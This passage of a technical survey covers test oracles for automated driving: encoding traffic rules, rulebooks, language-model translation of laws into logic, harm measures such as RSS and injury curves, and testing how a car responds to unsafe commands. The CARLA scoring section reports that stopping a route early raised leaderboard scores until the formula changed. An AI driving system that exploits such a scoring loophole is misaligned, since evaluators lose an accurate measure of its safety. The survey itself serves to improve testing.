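A computer can check some rules only after someone picks a number. Article 38 doesn't specify how promptly a car must clear the junction, so Sun and colleagues chose two time steps and let users change the value. A phrase such as "without undue delay" would also need a number. "Safe distance" needs either a fixed gap or a formula that depends on speed, such as the one in responsibility-sensitive safety, a published model of safe driving.

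Chang and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They used a dataset of 92 scenarios in which people had compared pairs of possible paths, and checked how often their rules ranked each pair the same way people did. Testing whether the centre of the car, rather than its whole outline, stayed on the correct side of the road changed the ranking in 69 comparisons and lowered agreement from 81.0% to 79.0%. Changing how they sorted neighbouring vehicles into front, left and right altered only 23 rankings, but it changed which rule decided the result in 251 comparisons. An oracle's verdicts can therefore stay the same while the rules that decide them change, which matters if a developer uses those rules to work out what to fix.

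### Exceptions

A driving rule can have many exceptions. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 rules from court decisions about the solid white line on German roads. A driver must not cross the line to turn left or to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence, but may cross it if it marks the edge of the carriageway. Properly stowed cargo may stick out over the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and doesn't endanger oncoming traffic. One rule permits crossing "only in exceptional cases", which no formula can check until someone lists the cases.

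Some exceptions apply to nearly every rule. A police officer's signal overrides a temporary sign, which overrides a permanent sign, which overrides the everyday rules. A red-light formula that omits this exception will fail a car that an officer has waved through. Adding "unless an officer directs otherwise" to hundreds of formulas is laborious and easy to get wrong, so it is better to define an explicit order of precedence.

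### Rules that conflict

An oracle that requires the car to obey every rule will fail it for crossing a solid line, even when that is the only clear way around an obstacle blocking the lane. *Rulebooks* rank the rules instead. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them at the self-driving company nuTonomy and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

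In a rulebook, each rule r gives every possible run x a violation score r(x) of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. The score can reflect how a rule is broken. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess speed. The rules are ordered by priority, though some may not be ranked against each other. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which x scores better.

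Their example has four paths near an obstacle. A score of 1 means a violation.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer than a |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer than b |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. These two rankings make path a the worst and path c better than path d. The rulebook doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance, so it doesn't settle whether the car should squeeze past in its lane (b) or cross the boundary (c). Path b is better if lane keeping ranks higher, and path c is better if clearance does. Censi and colleagues leave such gaps on purpose, to give developers freedom where the regulator has no preference, but a gap can leave a test oracle unable to determine which of two runs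 was better. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) closes the gaps by sorting the rules into classes of equal priority and ranking all the classes.

Priorities can also encode contested choices. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, the car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other lane. They rank avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. The same ranking could lead the car to choose a worse crash over a milder one if it would be to blame only for the milder one. Ideally, Censi and colleagues write, national regulations would set the priorities after public debate.

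With 19 rules, there are more than 10³⁵ possible orders. Chang and colleagues make the problem manageable by ranking seven groups of rules, with safety-critical rules such as avoiding collisions at the top. They then calculate an error value by adding 2ᵐ for each violated rule, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. In a strict order of four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds more to the error value (8) than breaking the other three together (7).

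The ranking agreed with people's preferences in 80.9% of comparisons, leaving out its progress and comfort rules, which the data could not test. A typical annotator matched the majority about 84% of the time, so the ranking comes close to what any fixed order could achieve. One failure involved pedestrians who walked close to the car. The rules favoured swerving to keep a distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. None of the 19 rules concerns traffic lights, so a tester can't use the agreement figure to judge how to rank running a red light against breaking any other rule.

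### Moving to another country

Traffic law differs between countries, and details such as speed limits differ between cities. Laws also change on fixed dates, so a test needs to record which version it used. A formula that is correct in one place may be wrong in another. For example, Article 38 doesn't require a full stop before a right turn on red, so an oracle built on it would pass a car that turns without stopping, even in a place where the law requires a stop.

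Censi and colleagues propose a base rulebook that each jurisdiction extends. They prove that three operations preserve the strict preferences of the base: adding a priority between two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. Having to add new rules at the bottom is restrictive. A local rule about school buses presumably belongs well above passenger comfort, but inserting it there can overturn preferences set by the base.

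In his doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Methodology for Specifying and Testing Traffic Rule Compliance for Automated Driving*, Glatzki (2023) analyses which limits on behaviour follow from fixed road features such as signs and lane markings. He expresses these limits as a few attributes of each stretch of road, including the speed limit, the boundaries the car may cross, who has priority, and whether overtaking is allowed. Together these attributes define a "behaviour space" of legal driving. Software derives them from a detailed map of the operational design domain (ODD), and formulas in predicate logic turn them into measurable failure criteria.

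The same formulas can then be used for a motorway and a city street, because the attributes account for local differences. Glatzki also breaks the requirements down by ADS component, so a tester can check whether a violation began with, say, a misread sign or a bad plan. He applied the method to test drives with an automated prototype and found defects in how it interpreted and followed the rules. However, the approach depends on the map, so if the map has the wrong speed limit, the oracle will check against that wrong limit.

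### Rules a car must follow and rules it should follow

The UK Highway Code distinguishes between "must", which has legal backing, and "should", which is advice. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) kept this distinction in a program called RoTRA. They went through all 307 rules by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. They had to split some rules, and others had no use, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility.

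The car sends RoTRA its context (standard or emergency), its beliefs and its intentions. RoTRA finds every rule whose conditions are all among these inputs, such as believing the light is red and intending to approach it, and returns the rules' actions, each with its label. The car makes the final decision. RoTRA doesn't check whether the actions conflict, and it doesn't account for police officers taking precedence over signs.

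Collenette and colleagues then built a small driving test in a grid world, where cars move from cell to cell. The test included a traffic light, a slow car to overtake, and a right turn across oncoming traffic (the UK drives on the left). Every test car aimed to finish as fast as possible. The "reactive" car followed all of RoTRA's advice, while the "morally bankrupt" car followed only the "must" actions.

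Both cars obeyed the traffic light. After overtaking, the reactive car returned to the left lane, but the morally bankrupt car stayed in the overtaking lane. At the right turn, the reactive car waited for a gap, while the morally bankrupt car turned in front of traffic. Collenette and colleagues would pass the reactive car and fail the morally bankrupt one. A third car, which also looked up the rules for its next predicted state, behaved like the reactive car.

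An oracle that checks only specific legal duties would have passed the morally bankrupt car. RoTRA's "must" actions also include driving with consideration for others, but the car could not act on this because nobody had defined it. The "should" rules partly define it. The test is only a demonstration, because the researchers judged simple cars by watching them and assumed each car reported its beliefs truthfully.

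### Translation by language models

Writing hundreds of formulas by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models instead. One system, TR2MTL, used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate German and international traffic rules into a temporal logic, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

Zin and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, translate their 20 solid-line rules into Prolog. When it translated the English text directly, with 19 worked examples to imitate, it got 12 rules right. When people first rewrote the rules in more regular English, it got 11 right. It got 15 right with no examples and a prompt that made it identify who does what and describe the traffic scene before writing the logic. This last method corrected four errors from the direct translation and made one new one, so with only 20 rules the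 improvement could be due to chance.

A syntax check would miss these errors. For a lane from which drivers may go straight or turn left, the direct translation used "and" instead of "or". All three methods failed on a rule that forbids starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to finish without crossing the line. "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent prohibition, partly because Prolog has no built-in "until". The model also wrote conditions such as "safe distance" without giving a distance. Newer models would probably make fewer logical errors, but they would still have no number to translate where the law doesn't give one.

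In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the small model Qwen3-8B to find which of 310 Chinese provisions apply to a scenario and to list what the car must and must not do. They trained it to match provisions with a structured list of 227 scenario features, such as a T-junction or a solid line. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word overlap between the model's requirements and a human-written reference rose to 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, about double the scores of the best alternative.

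Word overlap is a weak test of legal meaning. "The car must stop before the line" and "the car must stop after the line" share six of seven words and would score 0.86. Jian and colleagues got a more convincing result from a field test, in which their system monitored 20 automated vehicles on real roads with simulated traffic. The system detected that 85% of the vehicles made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings and more than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority. Experts confirmed these violations.

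### Who checks the formula

Zin and colleagues needed people to decide which translations were correct, and *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) also warns that language models' translations into temporal logic need accurate human supervision. But people may make mistakes too. *STL* (2023), short for "Surprisingly Tricky Logic", tested whether people with and without training in formal methods could validate a system's behaviour from its temporal-logic specification. The results suggest that such specifications are not inherently readable, and that experts overestimate how readable they are. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that reading and writing formulas are separate skills, so someone who writes good specifications may still misread a colleague's.

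Lawyers know what a legal provision means but seldom read temporal logic, so one pipeline that Manas and colleagues describe first expresses the rule in structured English and diagrams called "Lawmaps", which legal experts can check before programmers use the result. Chi and colleagues had a senior traffic police officer, two developers of automated driving systems and two test engineers review the risk weights a language model had assigned to each violation. Reviewing those weights can't reveal errors in a formula, such as failing to check whether a pedestrian was hindered.

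Lawyers and police officers can, however, watch a car turn right in front of a pedestrian, or wait at an empty junction, and judge whether it broke the law. A tester can collect these judgments, run the formula on the same traces and look for disagreements. The three right-turn runs in the table above would have exposed both faults in the Article 38 formulas. The method finds only the mistakes that its example runs trigger, so the collection needs unusual but lawful runs, such as one where the car is already past the line when the light turns red, as well as obvious offences.

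## How harm is measured and why it differs from breaking a rule

Even a perfect formula for detecting red-light violations doesn't measure whether anyone was hurt. In the yellow-light scenario, the car that holds 50 km/h from 45 m runs the red light and reaches the crossing at 3.60 seconds. It hits a pedestrian who steps into its path at 3.5 seconds and misses one who steps out at 4.5 seconds. The car's driving and its violation are the same in both runs.

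Testers therefore need to record harm outcomes separately. A **harm outcome** is injury, damage or other loss in a run, whether or not the car broke a rule. The two questions give four combinations:

| | Someone comes to harm | Nobody comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The car breaks a rule** | It crosses on red and hits the pedestrian who steps out at 3.5 s | It crosses on red, and the pedestrian steps out at 4.5 s |
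| **The car keeps the rules** | It crosses on yellow from 40 m and hits a pedestrian who steps out against their own signal at 3.1 s | It brakes at 2.1 m/s² and stops at the line |

An oracle that checks only the signal gives the car in the bottom left a pass, although a tester who has also formalised a duty of care might fail it. The car in the top right avoided a collision only by luck. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s crosses the path of a car 1.8 m wide in about 1.3 seconds. If the car is 4.5 m long and never brakes, it hits anyone who enters its path between about 2.3 and 3.9 seconds. If the pedestrian is equally likely to enter at any moment in the first ten seconds, about 16% of runs end in a collision and the other 84% look harmless.

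### From contact to injury

The simplest measure of harm is whether the car collided with anyone or anything. This measure doesn't distinguish a scraped bumper from a death, so testers usually record the impact speed as well.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a response time t. The impact speed is

√(v² − 2 × 6 × (20 − v × t))

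where v is 13.9 m/s. With a response time of half a second, the car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. With a full second, it hits them at 39 km/h. Both runs count as one collision.

An **injury-risk curve** shows the probability of an injury of a given severity at each impact speed. Researchers fit these curves to records of real crashes. *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions of Real-World Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Collisions* (2025) cites an analysis of 2,127 collisions between cars and pedestrians from 1999 to 2007. In that analysis, the risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h.

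One way to fit such a curve is an ordered probit model, which *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) applied to injuries recorded by police. The model has the form

P(injury at least this severe) = Φ(β × speed − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, β shows how strongly speed matters, and c is a cut-off that is higher for worse injuries. For pedestrians, β was 0.033, presumably per km/h. If the risk of a certain injury were 30% at 40 km/h (an invented starting point), the model would put it at about 42% at 50 km/h.

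A curve based on speed alone averages over people who differ greatly. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) lists the pedestrian's age and the vehicle's size and type as other factors, but models only speed. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, makes a rough correction for children by using a lower threshold for them. It estimates the probability that a simulated crash causes an injury of at least level 3 ("serious") on a standard medical scale, and counts a serious injury event when this probability reaches 1.5% for a child pedestrian, 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, or 5% in a crash between vehicles (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, 2022).

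These thresholds make the events easy to count but discard information. A crash that gives an adult pedestrian an 11% chance of serious injury counts the same as one with a 90% chance, and one with a 9% chance doesn't count at all. Adding up the probabilities would avoid this.

A coarser method sorts crashes into severity classes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) used four, from S0 to S3, based on what the car struck or what struck it, the impact speed and the angle. All eight real crashes in which another vehicle ran into a stopped Waymo car fell into S0, the mildest class. A plain collision count would give them the same weight as eight collisions with pedestrians.

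### Time to collision and near misses

Most simulated runs end without contact, and testers still want to know how close they came. **Time to collision** (TTC) is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction:

TTC = gap / closing speed

A car 20 m behind a slower one and closing at 8 m/s has a time to collision (TTC) of 2.5 seconds. If two cars both travel at 20 m/s with only 10 m between them, the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite. The rear driver is still in danger, because the front car could brake at any moment.

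TTC also misses some close calls with pedestrians. In the yellow-light scenario, the back of a 4.5 m car clears the near edge of the crossing at 3.92 seconds. If a pedestrian steps into the lane there at 4.0 seconds, TTC is undefined because the car is moving away and no collision lies ahead. Testers can instead measure post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving. It is 0.08 seconds for this pedestrian and 0.58 seconds for the one who steps out at 4.5 seconds.

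Near misses are useful because they are much more common than crashes. The American study SHRP2 recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their usual journeys. When researchers searched its database for dangerous events in which another vehicle cut in or merged, they found 682 near-crashes and three crashes. But a car with few near misses won't necessarily have few crashes. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) doubt that the relationship holds in rare, difficult situations, which matter most here.

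### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed a measure, **responsibility-sensitive safety** (RSS), that handles the two cars at equal speed. It formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

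For the first rule, they calculate how much room the rear car needs in the worst case. The front car, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the model allows for. The rear car, travelling at speed v_r, accelerates at rate a during its response time ρ, then brakes at only b_min.

1. During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ².
2. Its speed has risen to v_r + aρ, so it needs another (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min to stop.
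3. The front car stops after v_f² / 2b_max.

The rear car needs a gap that covers the difference:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Comparing only the stopping points is enough because the model assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. After the two speeds become equal, the rear car is faster, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

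Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², minimum own braking of 4 m/s² and maximum lead braking of 8 m/s². Then

d_min = 10 + 0.375 + 57.78 − 25 ≈ 43 m

This is a little more than the two-second gap that many driving instructors teach. The two cars 10 m apart are 33 m too close, even though their TTC is infinite.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A response time of one second raises the distance to about 63 m. If the rear car must allow for the front car stopping instantly, the last term disappears and the distance becomes 68 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that assumptions this cautious would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the values.

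They also prove that a car following the rule never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later confirmed this for movement along the lane with KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems. Both proofs hold only within the model, which assumes that the front car never slows faster than b_max. If the front car crashes into a stationary lorry, it can slow faster than that, and the car behind may hit it despite having kept its distance.

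### Who was at fault

RSS also defines fault. A situation becomes dangerous when two cars are too close both along the road and sideways. Each car must then make a "proper response". The rear car, for example, may not exceed the acceleration a during its response time, and afterwards must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If the cars collide, whichever one failed to respond properly is responsible. A car that has behaved properly must still swerve or brake to compensate for another car's mistake if it can do so without endangering others.

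Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, used this definition to select useful tests. They wrote the RSS rules in signal temporal logic and generated 1,000 random ten-second runs on a three-lane highway, with one car under test and two others manoeuvring at random. They checked each run against RSS and against a simpler rule that the car must never come within a fixed distance of another.

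| | Kept the fixed distance | Came too close |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed RSS** | 387 | 384 |
| **Violated RSS** | 19 | 210 |

The tested car failed the simpler rule in 594 runs, but in 384 of them it had done everything RSS required. Hekmatnejad and colleagues call these 384 tests meaningless because they reveal no fault in the car. In the 19 runs in the bottom left, the car drove improperly but without consequence, like the lucky car at the red light.

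However, the split depends on the values they chose. They set the front car's hardest braking at 2.5 m/s² and the rear car's minimum braking at 4 m/s², although the formula assumes that the front car's value is the higher of the two. With their values, the required gap between two cars at 20 m/s is zero. Some of the 384 dismissed runs may therefore include driving that most people would consider dangerous.

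Waymo uses a cruder test of fault in its collision count. It leaves out crashes in which another road user hits only the back of its car or its car is stationary. This is reasonable when the car is waiting at a red light, but less so when it has stopped for no reason in a fast lane. The injury count does include such crashes.

### Comparison with a competent human driver

A crash can be preventable even when the car is not at fault. A car that crosses on yellow and hits a pedestrian may have broken no rule, but a good driver might have noticed the pedestrian edging forward and slowed down. The United Nations regulations of June 2026 require an automated driving system (ADS) to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation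 document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply that standard and doesn't presume any one approach is better.

One approach is to run the same scenario twice, once with the ADS and once with a **reference driver model**, a program that imitates a human driver's reactions. If the model avoids a crash that the ADS did not, the crash was preventable. An earlier UN regulation for automated lane-keeping, R157, includes two such models for three motorway situations: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead moves out of the lane and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes.

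The first model detects a cut-in when the other vehicle strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds, and then brakes hard, at up to 7.6 m/s². The second model uses graded levels of danger instead of fixed thresholds, so it can start by braking gently.

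In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 cut-in near-crashes from SHRP2. They removed the real driver's braking from each recording and kept the car at a constant speed until the model braked. The first model generally braked later than the humans and crashed in three cases. The second generally braked much earlier than the humans, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements.

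The choice of model can therefore decide whether a crash counts against the ADS. A tester using the first model would class any ADS crashes in those three situations as unpreventable, although real people avoided them. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because a near-crash is by definition a case in which the driver avoided a crash. Even so, a "competent and careful" driver should manage what 38 ordinary volunteers managed. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) adds that results under R157 depend on which parameters the tester uses to describe each situation.

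Waymo's reference driver is a model of a human driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. No real driver meets this standard, since everyone looks away sometimes. The model's response time is based on data from attentive human drivers. The simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best result. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced a driver responding to someone else's mistake.

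To pass, the ADS must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the model. Waymo applies this test to each group of similar scenarios, such as vehicles cutting across, then to all vehicle scenarios combined and all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined. The ADS may fail a scenario that the model passes if it does better than the model in others in the same group. The method covers only conflicts that other road users start, so Waymo needs other tests to catch a car that runs a red light.

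### Harm by doing nothing

A car can also harm someone by staying where it is. If the ADS stops at the red light and an ambulance comes up behind it in a single lane, the car delays help for a patient. The oracles described so far would all still pass it, because it obeys the signal and touches nobody. The car might also detect a sensor fault, pull over on a motorway at night and stay there. The test run usually ends once the car has stopped, before the passenger might get out and walk along the carriageway or run out of medication.

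To measure harm caused by a car's inaction, the tester needs a second run in which the car acts differently. If an ambulance gets through 40 seconds sooner when the car moves aside, the car's inaction delayed it by 40 seconds. Estimating the injury risk from that delay requires medical data that driving simulators don't contain. The draft UN regulation addresses the problem through a provision on unreasonable disruption to traffic, for which GlobalAutoRegs lists separate guidance.

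A test could instead require that the car never allow harm. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) tried to program this law in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*. They simulated a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, some of them lava, where a human walks towards a goal and a robot can save the human from the lava by standing in the way.

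The students first had to define every term. Injuring meant moving onto the human's tile, harm meant the human entering lava, and inaction meant not trying to stop them. The robot could see which way the human was facing and how close the lava was, but it couldn't know where the human was going. It therefore needed a danger threshold, and it began to intervene when the human was six tiles from lava.

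The robot saved humans who were heading for lava. But when the students moved the human's goal so that the whole route was safe, the robot still blocked the way because the route passed close to lava. A shorter threshold would reduce these false alarms but leave less time for real rescues. In another test with two humans, the robot saved one and failed to reach the other. It had complied under the students' definition because it had tried, but a human was still harmed.

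The law did not penalize the false alarms. Alvarez and colleagues point out that a robot could obey it by never letting its owner leave the house. Widening "harm" to include lost freedom would fix that, but people disagree about when help becomes interference. A car faces the same trade-off with a pedestrian at the kerb, who may or may not step out. If it stops for everyone who might step out, it will hardly move in a busy street and will delay any ambulance behind it.

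### What a single score hides

Many benchmarks combine violations, collisions and progress into one number. A widely used example is the public leaderboard for the CARLA simulator. As in LMDrive's driving score, a penalty factor reduces the percentage of the route completed. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current version, the factor is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ coefficient × number of infractions)

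| Infraction | Coefficient | Score for a completed route with one such infraction |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 50.0 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.70 | 58.8 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.60 | 62.5 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 80.0 |

The formula doesn't include impact speed, so a car that brakes and hits a pedestrian at 22 km/h gets a score of 50, the same as one that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h. A car that runs four stop signs at empty junctions also scores 50, as does one that drives faultlessly but completes only half the route. A car that runs three red lights without hitting anything scores 45.5, which is lower than the score for hitting a pedestrian.

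Averaging scores across routes makes harm even harder to see. If a car hits one pedestrian in 100 routes and drives the other 99 perfectly, its overall score is 99.5. Each additional pedestrian hit on the same route also lowers that route's score by less. The first takes away 50 points, the second 16.7 and the third 8.3.

The scoring formula can affect how developers build their systems. The previous version, described in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction, such as 0.5 for a pedestrian and 0.7 for a red light. Suppose a car runs one red light in each fifth of the route. Under the old formula, it scored 16.8 for finishing the route but 20.6 for stopping after three fifths. Participants discovered that stopping early could raise their scores, and CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. The same car now scores 33.3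 for finishing and 27.3 for stopping after three fifths.

The new formula removes that incentive, but progress can still offset an injury in the score. A developer who uses such a score to compare versions of an ADS should also list every collision with its impact speed and estimated injury risk. The developer should reject any version that hits a pedestrian whom the reference driver would have avoided, no matter how high its average score is.

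## What the vehicle should do when a command conflicts with a rule or endangers someone

Some violations and collisions begin with a user's command. In the yellow-light scenario, if the ADS obeyed "keep going" from 45 m, the car would cross the line on red and break the law. Braking would mean disobeying the passenger, at least for a while. The tester has to decide in advance which response is right, and there are other options besides obeying and refusing.

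### Six possible responses

| Response | Example | What the test must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | The light turns yellow at 40 m, and the car keeps going where the law allows it | When the command counts as complete, and which safety checks still apply |
| Delay | The light turns yellow at 45 m, and the car waits for green before it goes on | The event that ends the wait, and how soon afterwards the car must move |
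| Offer a safe alternative | The user wants to stop on the pedestrian crossing, and the car proposes the kerb beyond it | Which alternatives are acceptable, and whether the user must agree first |
| Ask | The user says "stop here", and the car asks whether they want to get out | Which detail is missing, and how the car drives until it gets an answer |
| Refuse | The user tells the car to ignore the red light, and it declines | The forbidden outcome, and what the car must tell the user |
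| Fall back to a safe stop | Glare hides the signal, and the car stops at the line | What triggers the stop, where the car may stop, and when it may move again |

A tester can't always distinguish these responses from the car's positions and speeds alone. Suppose the user says "turn right" at a red light where the law forbids turning on red. A car that delays the command turns once the light is green, but a car that refuses it and a car that never registered it both drive straight on. Only a message to the user distinguishes a refusal from a missed command, so the trace has to include the car's messages.

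Asking also takes time. If a question and its answer take 3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h covers 42 m of the 45 m to the line. The test should therefore require the car to start braking while it asks.

The reason for a refusal matters too, because a car that gives the wrong reason may well obey in another situation where it should refuse. Researchers at Tufts University programmed a robot to check five things before obeying: whether it knows how to do the action, is physically able to, can do so right now, is obliged to by its social role, and would violate a norm by doing it. According to IBTimes UK, the robot refused to walk off the edge of a table. A person could override a refusal only if the robot trusted them enough. A car might likewise refuse to open the boot because it has no motor for it, because it is moving, or because the speaker is a child.

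### Harm first, then rules, then commands

Asimov's laws of robotics rank preventing harm to humans above obeying their commands, but they don't mention traffic law. A natural extension for cars puts traffic rules between the two. This amounts to a rulebook with three levels. The car first selects the runs that cause the least harm, then the ones among those that break the fewest traffic rules, and finally the one closest to the user's command.

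The case for ranking rules above commands is that passengers can accept risks for themselves but not for other people. A driver with a green light relies on cross traffic to stop, and a passenger in another car has no right to remove that protection. The case for ranking harm prevention above rules is that most traffic rules exist to prevent harm. If a child runs into the road and the vehicle can avoid them only by crossing a solid line, staying behind the line would defeat the rule's purpose.

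The ranking doesn't work if taken literally, because all driving carries some risk and a car that put avoiding harm first would never drive. It would also break rules for tiny reductions in risk. Suppose staying in the lane carries a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury and crossing a solid line carries a chance of 0.9 in a million. The car would have to cross. The tester can prevent this by setting a threshold, such as one in 100,000, below which all risks count as equal. The car would then follow the rule and stay in its lane. But someone has to choose the threshold, and a high one would make the car ignore real danger.

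Some cases remain hard even with a threshold. Suppose a passenger with chest pain asks the car to hurry to a hospital 5 km away. The trip takes 6 minutes at 50 km/h and 4.3 minutes at 70 km/h, so speeding saves 1.7 minutes. But it also makes a collision much worse. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead, a car that takes one second to respond would hit them at 69 km/h instead of 39 km/h. Giving priority to preventing harm doesn't settle this, because someone may be harmed either way.

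The car also can't verify the emergency, and if claiming one made the car speed, anyone running late could claim one. A safer response is usually to call the emergency services, change the destination to the hospital and keep to the limit. A tester can check that the car does all three. An ambulance crew may also be able to meet the car on the way, which would make speeding even less useful.

A police officer waving the car through a red light is an easier case. The officer's signal legally overrides the traffic light, so the car breaks no rule by going. Avoiding harm still comes first, so the car should wait if a pedestrian is on the crossing. The difficulty is recognising who gave the order. A thorough test would include one branch with an officer, one with a bystander making the same gesture, and one where only the passenger claims that an officer is waving. The car should go in the first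 branch and wait in the other two.

The last case is a rider who tells the car to leave while people are standing around it. If they are just crossing the road, the car should wait. If they are threatening the rider, waiting could harm the rider, but driving into the people could kill someone. The car could reverse if the road behind is clear, even where a rule forbids reversing, because avoiding harm takes priority over following rules. If it can't get out, it can lock the doors and call for help. "Leave" might also mean that the rider wants to get out, and then locked doors would trap them. Even with that ranking, the car has to judge what the people outside intend, which cameras can't do reliably. The tester should write down the expected response for each version of the scene, and who decided on it.

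### Why following and refusing need a joint test

Testers have to use both safe and unsafe commands to find out whether a car can tell them apart. If all the commands are unsafe, a car that refuses everything will pass, and the same is true of a car that always obeys if all the commands are safe.

Language2Drive includes six safety-priority cases in which the user's command conflicts with a rule or is unsafe. In two of them, the user tells the car to park in an occupied bay. In the other four, the commands are to overtake at once when this is unsafe, follow another vehicle with a gap of less than a second, drive at 14 m/s (50 km/h) or more despite a speed limit, and cut in dangerously. The expected response is a safe fallback in two cases, a refusal in two and a restricted alternative in two.

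The six main systems carried out the dangerous request in 3 of 36 runs but drove safely in only 7. SimLingo never did what the user asked and never drove safely. Three runs met the full criteria, two by LMDrive and one by Qwen-Drive, all in cases that called for a refusal. No system produced a correct fallback or alternative.

Even LMDrive's two refusals are doubtful. It never completed a pair of opposite commands in the main test, so it may have failed to respond. A matching safe command, such as overtaking the same vehicle when the next lane is clear, would help show whether it refused or failed to respond, but the six cases don't include one.

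Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDriveVLA*, built a suite that tests both abilities. It has four parts:

- **Following:** 210 routes in the CARLA simulator with no other traffic and every light green, so that the car should carry out every command.
- **Unsafe in context:** 150 CARLA routes on which a command arrives just as a dangerous event begins. For example, the user says "increase the speed to 15 m/s" (54 km/h) while a pedestrian is crossing. The same command would be harmless on an empty motorway.
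- **Recorded scenes:** 300 real scenes in which the researchers replaced the navigation command with a left or right turn that would cause a collision or take the car out of its drivable area.
- **Hostile:** 15 CARLA routes with instructions that would be dangerous anywhere.

On the command-following routes, each command has its own stretch of road. For a lane change, the program checks which lane the car mostly occupies in the last 20% of that stretch. For a turn, the car must end within 15 m of the correct endpoint. Once the car fails a command, all later manoeuvres on the route also count as failed.

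SimLingo accepts one tag for prioritising instructions and another for prioritising safety. Xie and colleagues tested it with each tag and with neither, and compared it with their own model, SafeDriveVLA.

| Model | Safe commands followed | Collisions on the 150 unsafe routes | Traffic violations there | Routes driven successfully there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 52.4% | 66 | 60 | 36.7% |
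| SimLingo, instructions first | 55.6% | 166 | 57 | 12.7% |
| SimLingo, safety first | 55.6% | 60 | 61 | 38.0% |
| SafeDriveVLA | 83.0% | 38 | 9 | 67.3% |

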